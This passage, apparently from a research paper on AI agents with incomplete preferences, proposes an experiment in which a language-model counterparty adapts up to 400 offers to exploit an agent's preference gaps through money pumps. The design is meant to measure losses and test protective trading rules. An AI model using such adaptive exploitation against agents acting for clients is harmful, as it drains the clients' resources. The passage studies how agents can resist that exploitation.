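Andrews cites work by Chadwick and colleagues (2025) that comes closer to a real pump. They observed that a trader can exploit language models by building Dutch books from the models' incoherent probabilities and money pumps from their intransitive preferences. An agent with a stable gap need not have either fault. None of the studies described here first shows that an agent's gaps are stable and then lets an AI counterparty adapt its offers to that agent.

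Such an experiment could put an agent in charge of a computing contract for a client who cares about speed and energy efficiency but has not said how to weigh them. The contracts would have scores like those of A and B, one for speed and one for efficiency, and the researchers would proceed as follows:

1. Run the souring test with several sizes of souring, in both orders and in separate sessions. Keep only agents that show a plateau and reliably choose A over A-. An agent that simply adds the two scores would be unsuitable, because it would value A and B equally at 14 and refuse to trade B for A-, which it would value at 12.
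2. Give the agent A and let a counterparty make up to 400 offers. In some runs the counterparty follows a fixed script that repeats refused offers. In others it is a language model that sees the agent's replies and earns whatever it can extract.
3. Compare agents that have no special instructions with agents told to follow the status-quo rule or the look-back rule.
4. Repeat the runs with a counterparty that offers genuine gains, such as A+ after B, to measure what each rule costs when nobody is trying to exploit the agent.

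The researchers would score each run against the three guarantees by recording sure losses, the largest loss on either score, and missed gains. An agent that tosses a coin at every gap should lose about 100 units to the script over 400 offers, as calculated earlier. If the language model extracted more than the script, the difference would show how much adaptation adds.

The agents that Cullen and colleagues trained to have no preference between shorter and longer courses of events would be natural subjects if their gaps passed the souring test. The researchers should also spread some runs over several sessions. GPT-OSS-120B was nearly coherent when it considered all the events together, but much less so when the questions came separately. An agent that starts each session without a record of its earlier trades also cannot apply the look-back rule. If an agent with a complete record and clear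 instructions still traded B for A-, it would have failed to follow the rule, which forbids that trade.
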